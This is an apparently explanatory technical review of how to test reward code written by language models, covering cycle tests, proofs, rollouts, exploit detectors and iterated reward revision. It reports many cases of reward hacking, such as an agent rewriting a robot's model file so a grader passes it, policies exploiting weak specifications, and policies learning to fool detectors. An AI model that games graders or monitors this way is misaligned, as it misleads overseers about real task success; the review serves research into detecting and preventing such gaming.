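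A sandbox doesn't make the reward itself sensible. All 50 functions that Ahmadi and colleagues collected had passed the four stages, but three of them badly harmed training. Training with the fixed rewards alone led to a score of 0.609 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines correct answers with correct formatting. Adding one of the three functions reduced the score to 0.059, 0.105 or 0.172, depending on the function. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the drops to large penalties that didn't depend on whether the answer was right, so these look like failures to learn rather than exploits.

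### Three tests for the box-carrying code

The original box-carrying code gives 0.1 for each step of contact and 5 for delivery. A programmer might test it like this:

```python
def test_single_states():
    assert compute_reward(False, False) == 0.0
    assert compute_reward(True, False) == 0.1
    assert compute_reward(True, True) > compute_reward(True, False)
```

The code passes its execution tests, and it would pass even a test of all four combinations of its two yes-or-no inputs. The fault appears only when the rewards add up over an episode. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) warns that agents may "farm" intermediate rewards for this reason.

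The second test compares whole trajectories:

```python
def episode_return(steps, gamma):
    return sum(gamma**t * compute_reward(touching, delivered)
               for t, (touching, delivered) in enumerate(steps))

deliver = [(False, False)]*5 + [(True, False)]*14 + [(True, True)]
hold    = [(False, False)]*5 + [(True, False)]*95

def test_delivery_beats_holding():
    assert episode_return(deliver, 1.0) > episode_return(hold, 1.0)
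```

The reward code fails this test, as it should, because delivering the box returns 6.5 and holding it returns 9.5. The test doesn't require training a policy that holds the box, but someone has to think of including that behavior. The test also has to match the training set-up, because the same code would pass with a discount factor of 0.95 or a time limit of 60 steps.

Text2Reward's cube-stacking task shows why the second kind of test matters. GPT-4's first reward function gives 5 when the cube is in place, still and released. While the robot holds the cube in place, the function gives up to 3 per step, with 1 each for the hand's position, the grasp and the cube's position. A test comparing those two states would pass, because releasing the cube gives more reward than holding it. The trained robot stacked the cube and never let go. If success ends the episode, holding on is worth about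 20 in total and letting go only 5, at a discount factor of 0.85, the lower of the two that Xie and colleagues used on this benchmark. If success doesn't end the episode, the robot may never have discovered that letting go gives more reward.

Hand-built states are still useful for finding lines that never have an effect. GPT-4's second revision of the stacking code includes a bonus of 3 for releasing the cube, but no state can trigger it because the line is inside a branch that runs only while the robot is grasping the cube.

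The third test doesn't depend on anyone guessing the exploit. It checks that no *cycle*, a sequence of steps that ends in the state where it started, earns a positive total. The box code only distinguishes between being away from the box, holding it and delivering it. Delivery ends the episode, so it can't be part of a cycle, which leaves three basic cycles:

```python
def step_reward(before, after):
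    return compute_reward(touching_box=(after == "holding"),
                          delivered=False)

cycles = [("away", "away"),
          ("holding", "holding"),
          ("away", "holding", "away")]

def test_no_paying_cycle():
    for cycle in cycles:
        total = sum(step_reward(a, b)
                    for a, b in zip(cycle, cycle[1:]))
        assert total <= 0
```

| Cycle | Total under the original code | Total with the potential, γ = 1 |
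|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 0 | 0 |
| Keep holding | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pick up the box and let go | 0.1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The original code fails on two of the three cycles, and the potential-based version passes on all of them. The test does not distinguish between positions of the agent or the box, which is safe here because any loop in the full environment is also a loop in the simplified one.

### What the cycle test rules out

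Any trajectory consists of a route that visits no state twice, plus any cycles. If no cycle has a positive total reward, removing the cycles never lowers the undiscounted return. The agent therefore can't earn more than it could on some route without repeated states, however long the episode lasts. This holds for every policy, including ones nobody has trained.

The test would also have rejected the DoorKey function that gave 0.02 for every forward step. If the agent moves one square forward and then turns right, and does this four times, it ends up on the same square, facing the same way, and has earned 0.08 in reward.

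The tester has to decide what counts as the same state. If reward code uses a flag to give a bonus only once, the state should include the flag, or the test will treat the bonus as repeatable. The state should usually exclude a step counter. With the counter included, no state would recur, so there would be no cycles to check and every reward function would pass.

The third test also misses exploits that give reward only once. For example, the box code fails to remove a potential of 6 when time runs out, so holding the box yields more reward than delivering it, even though every cycle totals zero. The second test catches this exploit, so it makes sense to run both.

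### What it costs, and what it wrongly rejects

A computer can check all the cycles in a small environment at once. DoorKey-8×8 has at most about 16,000 states, found by multiplying 36 squares, four directions, 37 places for the key (including the agent's hand) and three door conditions. The number of simple operations the Bellman–Ford algorithm needs is at most roughly the number of states times the number of possible steps between them. With seven actions, that is about 1.8 billion, which is manageable.

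The number of states grows much too quickly for this to work on most robots. An arm with seven joints, each limited to ten positions and ten speeds, already has 10¹⁴ states. One way around listing the cycles is to look for a function Φ that satisfies

r(s, s′) ≤ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every possible step from s to s′. Around any cycle, the right-hand side adds up to zero, so the rewards can't add up to more than zero. In a finite environment, such a Φ exists whenever no cycle pays. A program can then check single steps instead of whole cycles, but it still has to check all of them or prove the inequality mathematically.

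Checking a random sample of steps takes less computation but is a much weaker test. If 0.1% of steps violate the inequality, 1,000 random checks have a 37% chance of missing every violation, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 checks. A policy in training learns to repeat steps that earn reward, so it can reach violations more often than random sampling does.

The cycle test also rejects some useful reward functions. Text2Reward taught a simulated four-legged robot to wave one leg, with 95% success, using code that rewards movement in that leg's joints and penalises other movement. Waving is a cycle, and the code is meant to reward it. Survival bonuses for walking robots fail the test for a similar reason, although a moderate bonus can help.

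Even in the box task, the test is stricter than necessary. If the contact reward is only 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99, waiting one more step reduces the discounted delivery reward by about 0.05 and gains only about 0.01. The best policy delivers promptly, but the code still fails because holding the box earns a positive reward. Some harmless potential-based shaping also fails when rewards are discounted. A failed test is therefore a reason to compare the cycle's reward with the reward for finishing the task, but not always a reason to discard the function.

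### What a proof adds

A literature search for 2025 and 2026 found no study that applies property tests or formal verification to model-written reward code. The closest work it found offers a proof about a formula that uses a model's scores, not about code written by a model. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model divide a task into subgoals and score each state from 0 to 1 for progress towards the current subgoal. They use the score as a potential and offer a proof that wrong scores can't change which policies are best. They note that Text2Reward and Eureka lack this guarantee, and they check their own result in a three-state environment with four sets of scores, including one about 20 times as large as the base reward.

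The proof appears to have a gap where the subgoal changes. The shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

and both terms use the current subgoal g. After the agent completes g, the next step subtracts the score for the new subgoal, so it no longer cancels the score for the old one. With γ = 1, suppose the plan has three subgoals and the score rises from 0 to 1 on each. An agent that completes the plan collects 3 in shaping rewards, and an agent that ignores it collects nothing. If one of the subgoals is pointless, the agent may still earn a bonus for completing it. Using the new subgoal in the first term would restore the cancellation. The three-state check couldn't reveal the problem because it has no subgoals.

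Tests establish how the code behaves on the tested inputs, while a proof establishes the stated property in every case it covers, provided that its description of the environment is accurate. Neither shows that the property captures the intended task. For example, the itch-scratching reward is the negative of the distance between the tool and the itch. Because it is never positive, it is trivial to prove that no cycle of actions earns a positive total reward, but the robot could still press hard enough to injure the patient.

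Software verification provides direct evidence of this problem. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks programs against a specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training language models to write Dafny programs, reinforcement learning raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%. But some of the models learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the problems. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

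In *Re:Form* (2025), a model wrote specifications for given code and earned reward when the two were consistent. It learned to write specifications so weak that they passed trivially. The researchers then added a reward for specifications provably at least as strong as a correct reference. This fix requires a correct reference, which the designer of a reward for a new task usually doesn't have.

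## What can rollouts of the trained policy establish?

An execution test can catch an exploit only if someone thinks of that exploit or of a property that rules it out. Running the trained policy requires neither, because training has already searched for behaviour that earns more reward than it should.

In the box-carrying task, by the earlier estimate, a random agent holds the box until time runs out about once in 22,000 attempts, so a stored set would need about 66,000 random trajectories to have a 95% chance of containing the exploit. A policy that has learned to exploit the original code holds the box in nearly every episode, so one rollout is usually enough to reveal it.

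Rollouts also help distinguish an exploit from a failure to learn, because the designer can compare the policy's return with that of a scripted trajectory that does the task properly. Holding the box earns 9.5, while scripted delivery at step 20 earns only 6.5, so more training with the same reward code wouldn't favor prompt delivery. If the policy's return were well below 6.5, it might need more training. Unlike a warning for high return and low success, this comparison needs no fixed threshold.

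Finding no exploit is harder to interpret. The reward code may be sound, but the policy may also exploit it too rarely for the sampled rollouts to include a case, exploit it in a way the detector misses, or not have learned the exploit yet.

### What 300 clean rollouts rule out

Suppose a designer runs 300 independent rollouts and finds no exploit. If the policy exploits the reward in a share p of episodes, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that is 4.9%, and for any higher rate it is smaller still. The designer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n clean rollouts, the upper limit is

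p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Searching over many rewards loosens the limit. If the search produces 80 policies that all exploit their rewards in 1% of episodes, about four of them will still have 300 clean rollouts by luck. The 1% limit is therefore unreliable for a policy chosen because its rollouts were clean. The standard correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by 80, so that the limits hold for all 80 policies at once.

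| Clean rollouts per policy | Limit for one policy | Limit when screening 80 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 22% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.25% |

Restoring the 1% limit for all 80 policies would take 734 clean rollouts each, or about 59,000 in total. Far fewer rollouts are needed if we choose a policy first and then run 300 new ones on only that policy. If all 300 are clean, the 1% limit applies, because the new rollouts played no part in the choice.

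The rollouts must also be independent. Many trained policies act almost deterministically, so ten rollouts from the same starting state may be nearly identical. If the 300 rollouts use only 30 starting states, the limit is closer to 9.5% than to 1%. The limit also applies only to the kind of starting states in the sample. A limit on how often a driving policy exploits its reward in light traffic doesn't apply to heavy traffic, and a limit from simulator rollouts doesn't apply to a real robot.

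Even a valid limit of 1% may be too high. A robot that scratches itches for 100 patients a day could injure one every day and stay within that limit. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean rollouts, which is feasible in a fast simulator but rarely on hardware.

The limit applies to one fixed policy, so it does not carry over after further training. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrated 0.1% of outputs, training with a weak penalty raised the share of those outputs to 96%. A sample of 300 outputs from the starting policy would have had a 74% chance of missing them entirely. Training makes rare behaviour more common when it earns extra reward, so a designer who resumes training needs new rollouts afterwards.

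### Rollouts of a policy that is still weak

A reward search would save a lot of computing time if it could judge reward code from rollouts early in training. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, studied when such judgements become reliable. Their method, which has the same name as the paper, works as follows:

1. Save a checkpoint, which contains the policy, the network that predicts its future rewards, and the state of the training algorithm.
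2. Make one copy for each candidate reward function and train each copy briefly on that function.
3. Run the resulting policies and score them all with the same success measure.
4. Repeat this to see whether the same reward function keeps winning, and by how much.
5. Do the same at a few later checkpoints. Then use one reward function throughout, switch from one to another partway through, or make no switch if the rankings are unclear.

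Because all the branches start from the same checkpoint, differences between candidates can't come from luck in earlier training. The extra training required is the number of checkpoints times the number of candidates times the length of each branch, so the method suits small sets of candidates.

The main task, FrankaCabinet, was to open a cabinet. People, not a language model, wrote the three reward functions. One gave frequent guidance for early training, one was close to the task itself, and the third was an alternative for later training. Wu and colleagues called a ranking informative if the same function won at least 75% of the repeats and the lower confidence limit on its lead was above 0.01. The table lists the winner as A, B or C wherever the ranking was informative.

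| Checkpoint | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| 1,000 | unclear | unclear | B | B |
| 1,500 | C | C | unclear | B |
| 2,000 | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |

At checkpoint 500, none of the branch lengths gave an informative ranking. Wu and colleagues explain that a weak policy hasn't reached the states where the reward functions differ. By the same reasoning, a policy that can't yet grip the box can't exploit a reward for gripping it, so its clean rollouts don't test that part of the code.

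The results don't show that rankings improve steadily with training. No ranking met the standard at checkpoint 2,000, and at 1,500 C ranked first in the short branches while B ranked first in the longest. The standard may also be too easy to meet. All the reported agreement rates are multiples of a quarter, which suggests four repeats per ranking. With three equally good candidates, at least three of four repeats would agree by chance a third of the time. The required lead makes chance agreement less likely to meet the standard but can't rule it out with so few repeats.

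Wu and colleagues then compared training on the task-like reward from the start with staged training, which begins with the guiding reward and switches later. Each row is an average over eight seeds.

| Training method | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Same, with extra training equal to the cost of RHYVE's branches | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Switch after 50 epochs | 0.389 | 0.163 |
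| Switch after 100 epochs | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Switching after 50 epochs raised final success from 0.022 to 0.163. Extra training alone produced most of the gain in peak success but none of the gain in final success. The results vary a lot between seeds. Staged training had the higher peak success on five of the eight seeds, and the difference in peaks is not statistically significant (p = 0.305).

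If epochs and checkpoints are in the same units, as the paper's tables suggest, the best schedule also switched rewards long before checkpoint 1,000, where the first informative ranking appeared. The gain is therefore better evidence for staging rewards than for using short branches to time the switch. When Wu and colleagues let a program switch rewards based on early rankings, average peak success was between 0.05 and 0.11, worse than using the task-like reward throughout.

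On two sets of reward functions written by a language model, staged training raised peak success, the only measure reported, from 0.211 to 0.639 for the less filtered set and from 0.145 to 0.207 for the more curated one. However, training without a switch did better on the three seeds used to choose a schedule for the curated set. In another test, RHYVE picked the best of three or five FrankaCabinet candidates every time, but the best of ten only half the time. Every method failed almost completely on a cube-stacking task, so the results gave no basis for ranking.

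RHYVE compares policies by success, so it misses any fault that the success measure misses. A reward function that teaches a humanoid to throw its package could win every branch if the measure counts the throw as a success.

### How reliable is the detector?

"No exploit in 300 rollouts" means that a detector flagged none. The detector may be a person, a program, or a model such as the Reward Design Agent's visual judge. If it catches each exploit with probability s, the upper limit on the exploit rate becomes roughly 1% divided by s. The limit is therefore about 2% if the detector catches half of all exploits. If it never catches a particular exploit, the rollouts set no limit on how often that exploit occurs.

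Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, show how unreliable a detector can be. They study language-model agents that carry out computer tasks and receive a score from an automatic grader. Human annotators reviewed 456 trajectories and found exploitation in 314. In one test, a language model received the task description, the trajectory as the agent experienced it, and the final outcome, and had to decide whether the agent had exploited the grader. It was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. (The paper describes the sample as 40 trajectories, but the error rates fit 40 of each kind better.)

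At those error rates, the detector would flag 35% of rollouts from a policy that exploited its reward in every episode and 62.5% from a policy that never did. A designer who chose the policy with fewer flags would therefore choose the one that exploits its reward.

The trajectory contains what the agent tried, but the annotators needed other records to settle many cases:

- the grader's source code, to see which attempts could affect the score;
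- the outcome record, to see whether an attempt did affect it;
- the environment's build files and the task configuration, to see whether the agent had the opportunity.

One agent had to write a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The program also rewrote the robot's model file, cutting the robot's mass to almost nothing and removing the damping in its joints, so that nearly any movement could pass the physics check. The agent's recorded actions were ordinary edits to its own program. The tampering would happen later, when the grader ran that program, so to detect it a reviewer had to read the code and know how the grader used it.

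BenchShield, the monitoring system, collects such records from the machine that runs the task. In a test on 144 runs, it reached a verdict on 126 and was right on 121, which is 96% of its verdicts and 84% of all runs. It wrongly flagged three honest agents. Among 60 deliberate exploits, it identified 50, reached no verdict on eight, and classified two as runs where the task was vulnerable but the agent hadn't exploited it. The 96% and the 36.4% come from different sets of runs, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly how much the extra records help.

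A detector also has to separate exploits from honest mistakes. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task for this purpose. An agent checks a set of orders against delivery records, and its score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The agent can raise the score dishonestly by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. To label an episode, a program replays it, reverses only the suspected manipulation in the final state, and recalculates the score. If the score falls, the manipulation had raised it. An agent that entered wrong quantities keeps its score, so the program labels the episode an honest failure.

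The table gives results for 14 exploit attempts and 35 honest failures by a small language model.

| Detector | Exploits caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to judge actions by their effect on the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told exactly which two actions count | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to judge by effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
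| Program with two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the smaller model's prompt mostly replaced missed exploits with false alarms, while Gemini made fewer errors overall. The program caught every attempt largely because the labels define an attempt by the same two rules the program uses.

Kezendirane also tested an exploit that neither the rules nor the prompts mention, in which the agent adds unrelated orders to its list and completes those. Gemini flagged none of the first five examples and none of 25 new ones, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly. By the formula above, zero out of 25 means its catch rate for this exploit is probably below 11%, and it may be zero. Three hundred rollouts without a flag from Gemini would therefore put no useful limit on how often this exploit occurs.

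Detectors trained on labelled examples can do much better. In *hacktrace* (2026), which covers shortcuts in code generation, trained detectors caught between 91% and 98% of shortcuts with a false-alarm rate of 1%. One of them caught only 71% where the agent could edit the tests. A human annotator agreed with 97% of the labels in a sample of 305 trajectories, so label errors probably explain little of that drop.

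For a robot, the extra records would include contact forces, the full simulator state, and the value of each reward term at every step. A video alone wouldn't show how hard the itch-scratching robot presses. A designer can also measure how often a detector catches exploits by testing it on rollouts that contain known ones, such as holding the box. That estimate covers only the kinds of exploit someone has thought to include.

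### Do exploits end if they are fed back?

Once rollouts reveal an exploit, the obvious next step is to revise the reward code so that it no longer rewards that behaviour. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, automate this step. GRACE has a language model write reward code from expert demonstrations, without a task description or a fitness score from a benchmark. It repeats three phases:

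1. The language model compares expert trajectories with trajectories from a random policy and writes reward functions that should give high values to expert states and low values to the others, which GRACE calls *negative* examples.
2. An evolutionary search improves the functions. The language model receives the code of a promising function and examples of states that it scores badly, and writes a new version. The search keeps the best functions.
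3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the best function. The policy's trajectories join the negative examples, and the search starts again.

The search ranks a reward function r by

f(r) = average over expert states of log D(s) + average over negative states of log(1 − D(s))

where D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)), and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken. D is close to 1 when the reward is high and close to 0 when it is very low. The function ranks well if expert states have a high D and negative states a low one.

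Adding the trained policy's own trajectories solves the main problem with stored data. If the policy finds a way to earn reward that no expert used, the states it visits in doing so become negative examples with high rewards. These examples lower f(r), and the language model receives them as errors to fix.

Sapora and colleagues ran this loop for ten rounds on four simulated walking and running tasks. They revised the reward only when it scored the new trajectories badly. The table shows average returns under each task's own reward, over five seeds. GAIL and AIRL, older methods that train a neural network instead of writing code, each received 200 expert trajectories.

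| Training reward | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward | 2,212 | 2,675 | 6,239 | 6,455 |
| GRACE with GPT-4o | 2,143 | 2,072 | 5,707 | 5,809 |
| GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2,106 | 2,229 | 6,085 | 5,921 |
| GAIL | 2,056 | 1,982 | 5,521 | 6,521 |
| AIRL | 2,028 | 2,108 | 4,308 | 6,512 |

GRACE roughly matched or beat the older methods on the first three tasks but did worse on Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model handles the long lists of numbers describing a humanoid's state poorly. These results show that reward code from the loop can train good policies, but not how much the feedback contributes, because there is no comparison with the loop switched off on the same tasks.

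Sapora and colleagues didn't add trajectories from trained policies for BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks, or for tasks in an Android phone's clock app. They considered this unnecessary because the reward functions already separated expert from negative states in the test data with an accuracy of 1.0. However, on a BabyAI task where the agent must open the door that matches a key, policies trained on GRACE's reward succeeded in 35% of episodes, compared with 79% for policies trained on the true reward. On a task with two doors, GRACE often wrote reward functions that ignored the order in which the agent should open them. On another task, its reward functions sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping two objects regardless of where they landed.

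Sapora and colleagues suggest fixing such mistakes by adding a suitable negative trajectory or by treating every state the trained policy visits as negative. The second option is automatic, but it also labels good behaviour as negative once the policy starts to do the task properly.

The box example shows what happens then. Suppose experts deliver the box at step 20, with 14 steps of holding it before the delivery. Holding makes up 70% of expert states and delivery 5%. A policy that holds the box for 95 of 100 steps spends 95% of its time holding it. For a classifier that can assign any score to any state, the best D is the state's share among expert states divided by the sum of its shares in the two sets. (GRACE's D has a more restricted form, so this is only an approximation.)

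| States in the negative set | Score for holding | Score for delivering |
|---|---|---|
| All from the policy that holds the box | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Half from holding, half from prompt delivery | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| All from prompt delivery | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As correct deliveries enter the negative set, the score for delivering falls from 1.00 to 0.67, but stays above the score for holding as long as the old exploit remains in the set. If the system discarded older trajectories, both scores would end up at 0.50, leaving no basis for the next reward function to reward delivering over holding. GRACE keeps its old negative examples, which guards against this.

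The problem is worse for a policy that finds a different but equally good way to do the task. If it carries the box around the left side of a table and every expert went right, the states on the left appear only in the negative set, so the best score for them is 0. Having a person or a success test sort the trajectories first would help, although a success test would also accept a policy that throws the box.

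Removing one exploit can also create another. In the Minecraft example, the agent went on to exploit the new penalty for having lava in view. This cycle may not end, because each revised reward function can contain new errors for the policy to exploit.

Repeated testing weakens the statistical limit too. Suppose a designer revises the code after every failed batch of 300 rollouts and stops at the first clean one. If every version leads to exploits in 1% of episodes, each batch has a 4.9% chance of being clean, and the designer will accept one of the first ten versions about 40% of the time. Allowing for ten attempts raises the limit from 1% to about 1.75%.

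### Updating the evaluator along with the policy

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) also provides evidence on repeated revision, but with learned reward models instead of code. The researchers trained a small language model for four rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers, a judge picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and used it to train the policy. The judge was a much larger reward model instead of a human, so they could measure how far the small reward model's scores drifted from the judge's.

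The gap between the two shrank each round but never closed, and the policy improved little after the third. In the first round, policies that moved far from the starting model ended with negative judge scores. In later rounds, policies that moved just as far still had positive scores.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked clearly better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample, which fits with GRACE's practice of keeping old negative examples. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier exploitation, even with a better reward model. For reward code, this suggests training a new policy after each revision instead of continuing with one that has learned the exploit. However, the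 judge in these experiments was correct by definition, whereas human judges would repeat some of their mistakes in every round.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt only to each other can settle on the same shortcuts. It recommends fresh human judgements or an evaluator trained to find the policy's exploits. A policy can also learn to exploit a detector that supplies part of its reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that simulated detectors often suppressed exploitation better than real detectors that had been at least as accurate before training. The simulated detectors made random errors, which a policy can't learn to exploit.

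*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind Auto MC-Reward) updates an executable reward system during training. The system scores a language model's writing and role-play by combining several steps, such as checklists and penalties. Every five training steps, another model examines the policy's recent outputs and proposes changes to the reward system. The current and proposed versions then score the same outputs. A new version replaces the current one only if it fixes the problem it was meant to address and keeps useful distinctions between good and bad outputs.

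Li and colleagues report less reward hacking than with earlier methods and the best final quality as rated by three judge models. They also found that a comprehensive but fixed reward system didn't stay reliable during training.

The replay has the same weakness as a preference check on stored trajectories. It scores outputs from a policy trained on the old reward, so it can't reveal an exploit that only the new reward encourages. The next update can correct such an exploit after five more training steps, but no update follows the last version of the reward. Only new rollouts of the final policy can show whether the policy exploits the last reward.

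## What changes when the trained policy is a language model?

When the policy is a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or word fragment), and an episode is often one complete answer. The reward usually comes once, at the end, from a program that runs the answer or compares it with a reference. The policy exploits this reward by writing a wrong answer that the program accepts (a *false positive*). It can't collect small bonuses along the way, as the DoorKey agent did by walking in circles. The program can also reject a correct answer (a *false negative*).

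Much of this training uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the policy samples a group of answers and the program scores each one. Every answer then gets an *advantage*:

A = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.47 and the other seven get −0.35. If seven pass, each gets only 0.35. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts, including false positives.

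The check may be code written by a model, code written by a person, or a *judge model* that reads each answer and gives a verdict. Findings about one may not apply to the others. For example, code usually gives the same verdict on the same answer, while a judge may respond to an answer's wording.

### Where models write the checks

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, are the most common case. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, recommend basing the main reward on running the code whenever tests are available. There are often too few hand-written tests, so models write more. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes how a model can write test cases directly or write a program that generates inputs.

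More tests catch more wrong programs. In *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which uses GPT-4o to write tests, 30% of the incorrect programs from three language models failed because they were too slow, a fault that small inputs rarely expose. But generated tests can violate the problem's constraints and reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) therefore filters generated tests against programs known to be correct.

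Other systems generate whole work environments, with files, tools, a request and a grader. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes a synthesis pipeline that admits a task only after trial runs show that it can be completed and that doing nothing earns a lower grade. The grading rules stay fixed and hidden from the policy.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, combine model-written code with learned reward models. Their system, RLAR, works as follows:

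1. GPT-5 receives a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer, and decides whether any tool in a shared library can score them. The library starts with one general-purpose reward model.
2. If no tool fits, GPT-5 adds one. For maths and programming, it plans up to five schemes and writes Python code for the best, such as code that extracts the final number or runs the program on test cases. For open-ended tasks, it searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a suitable reward model.
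3. The system analyses and runs new code before adding it to the library.
4. GRPO trains the policy on the scores from these tools.

The table gives results for the model Qwen3-8B. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, and LeetCode contains programming problems.

| Reward | Average, nine benchmarks | GSM8K | LeetCode | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.1 | 32.0 | 6.3 | 1,064 |
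| Chosen by people for each task | 44.4 | 95.3 | 8.5 | 693 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 45.9 | 92.0 | 21.5 | 1,462 |
| RLAR | 47.2 | 93.7 | 23.3 | 986 |

More than half of RLAR's lead over the human-chosen rewards comes from LeetCode. Feng and colleagues attribute RLAR's gains over these rewards partly to additional test cases. The human-chosen rewards may also be a weak baseline, since training with them made a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, worse.

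Policies trained on any of three learned reward models scored zero on GSM8K. They had learned to put every answer in the format of a different maths benchmark, and the reward models did not penalise this. The policy trained with GPT-5 as judge wrote much longer answers. RLAR avoided both problems, but these scores are for trained policies and don't measure how often the model-written checkers were wrong.

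### How often do model-written checks accept wrong answers?

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models could write programs that decide whether any proposed solution to a task is valid. Each model received the task's instructions and environment. The 222 tasks involved calling software tools, changing data in simulated services, or fixing code. The programs then judged 4,993 hidden test cases, of which 1,566 were valid solutions and 3,427 were invalid, including 798 deliberate attacks on the check.

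The correct verdicts came from the benchmarks' own checkers, which also needed an audit. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of the original 267 tasks because of faults in the source material. In 35 of those 45, the checker counted skipped tests as passes.

The table shows selected models, with rates in percent.

| Model that wrote the checks | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Attacks accepted |
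|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4 | 94.6 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8 | 96.0 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5 | 79.2 | 10.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1 | 89.5 | 3.7 |

Across all 19 models, the programs rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions. The remaining 3.7% to 20.8% includes crashes and missing verdicts, so it is an upper bound on the share they accepted. They accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of attacks.

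False negatives were far more common, and most came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. In GRPO, such a program gives every answer the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from that task. But these programs also reject every attack, so the attack figures understate how often the programs that do affect training accept one. In a separate batch, about a third of GPT-6-astra's programs rejected everything. If the same share applies to the table, its other programs accepted about 11% of attacks, compared with 7.4% across all its programs.

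Models could test their programs before submitting them, but the tests often had the same mistake as the program. One program rejected any solution that used a tool missing from its list of permitted tools. The list left out a harmless query that the task allowed. The model's own test solution didn't use that query, so the test didn't reveal the error, and the program rejected all nine valid solutions.

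*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) requires a model-written test of a code repair to fail on the faulty code and pass once the reference fix is in place. Qwen3.5-35B met this standard on 22.2% of tasks and GPT-5.6-sol on 87.8%. Training Qwen to write tests raised its rate to 62.2%. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of incorrect repairs rejected by model-written checks from 73.0% to 87.4%, which still leaves about one in eight that the checks don't reject.

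### When do wrong verdicts harm training?

Suppose a check accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of correct ones, and is otherwise random. A correct answer then earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f. The difference is

J = 1 − f − m

With f = 15% and m = 30%, J is 0.55. Correct answers still receive more reward than wrong ones, so training moves in the right direction but more slowly.

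Gupta and Joshi review experiments that partly support this. When researchers reversed the verdicts of a rule-based maths check on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added such errors to a rule-based check. In one experiment, the check accepted any answer containing a certain keyword. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct check. When a keyword worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

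Existing tests can be flawed without causing such a collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 programming problems. One version earned reward for passing the benchmark's original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Each version trained for 400 steps with five random seeds.

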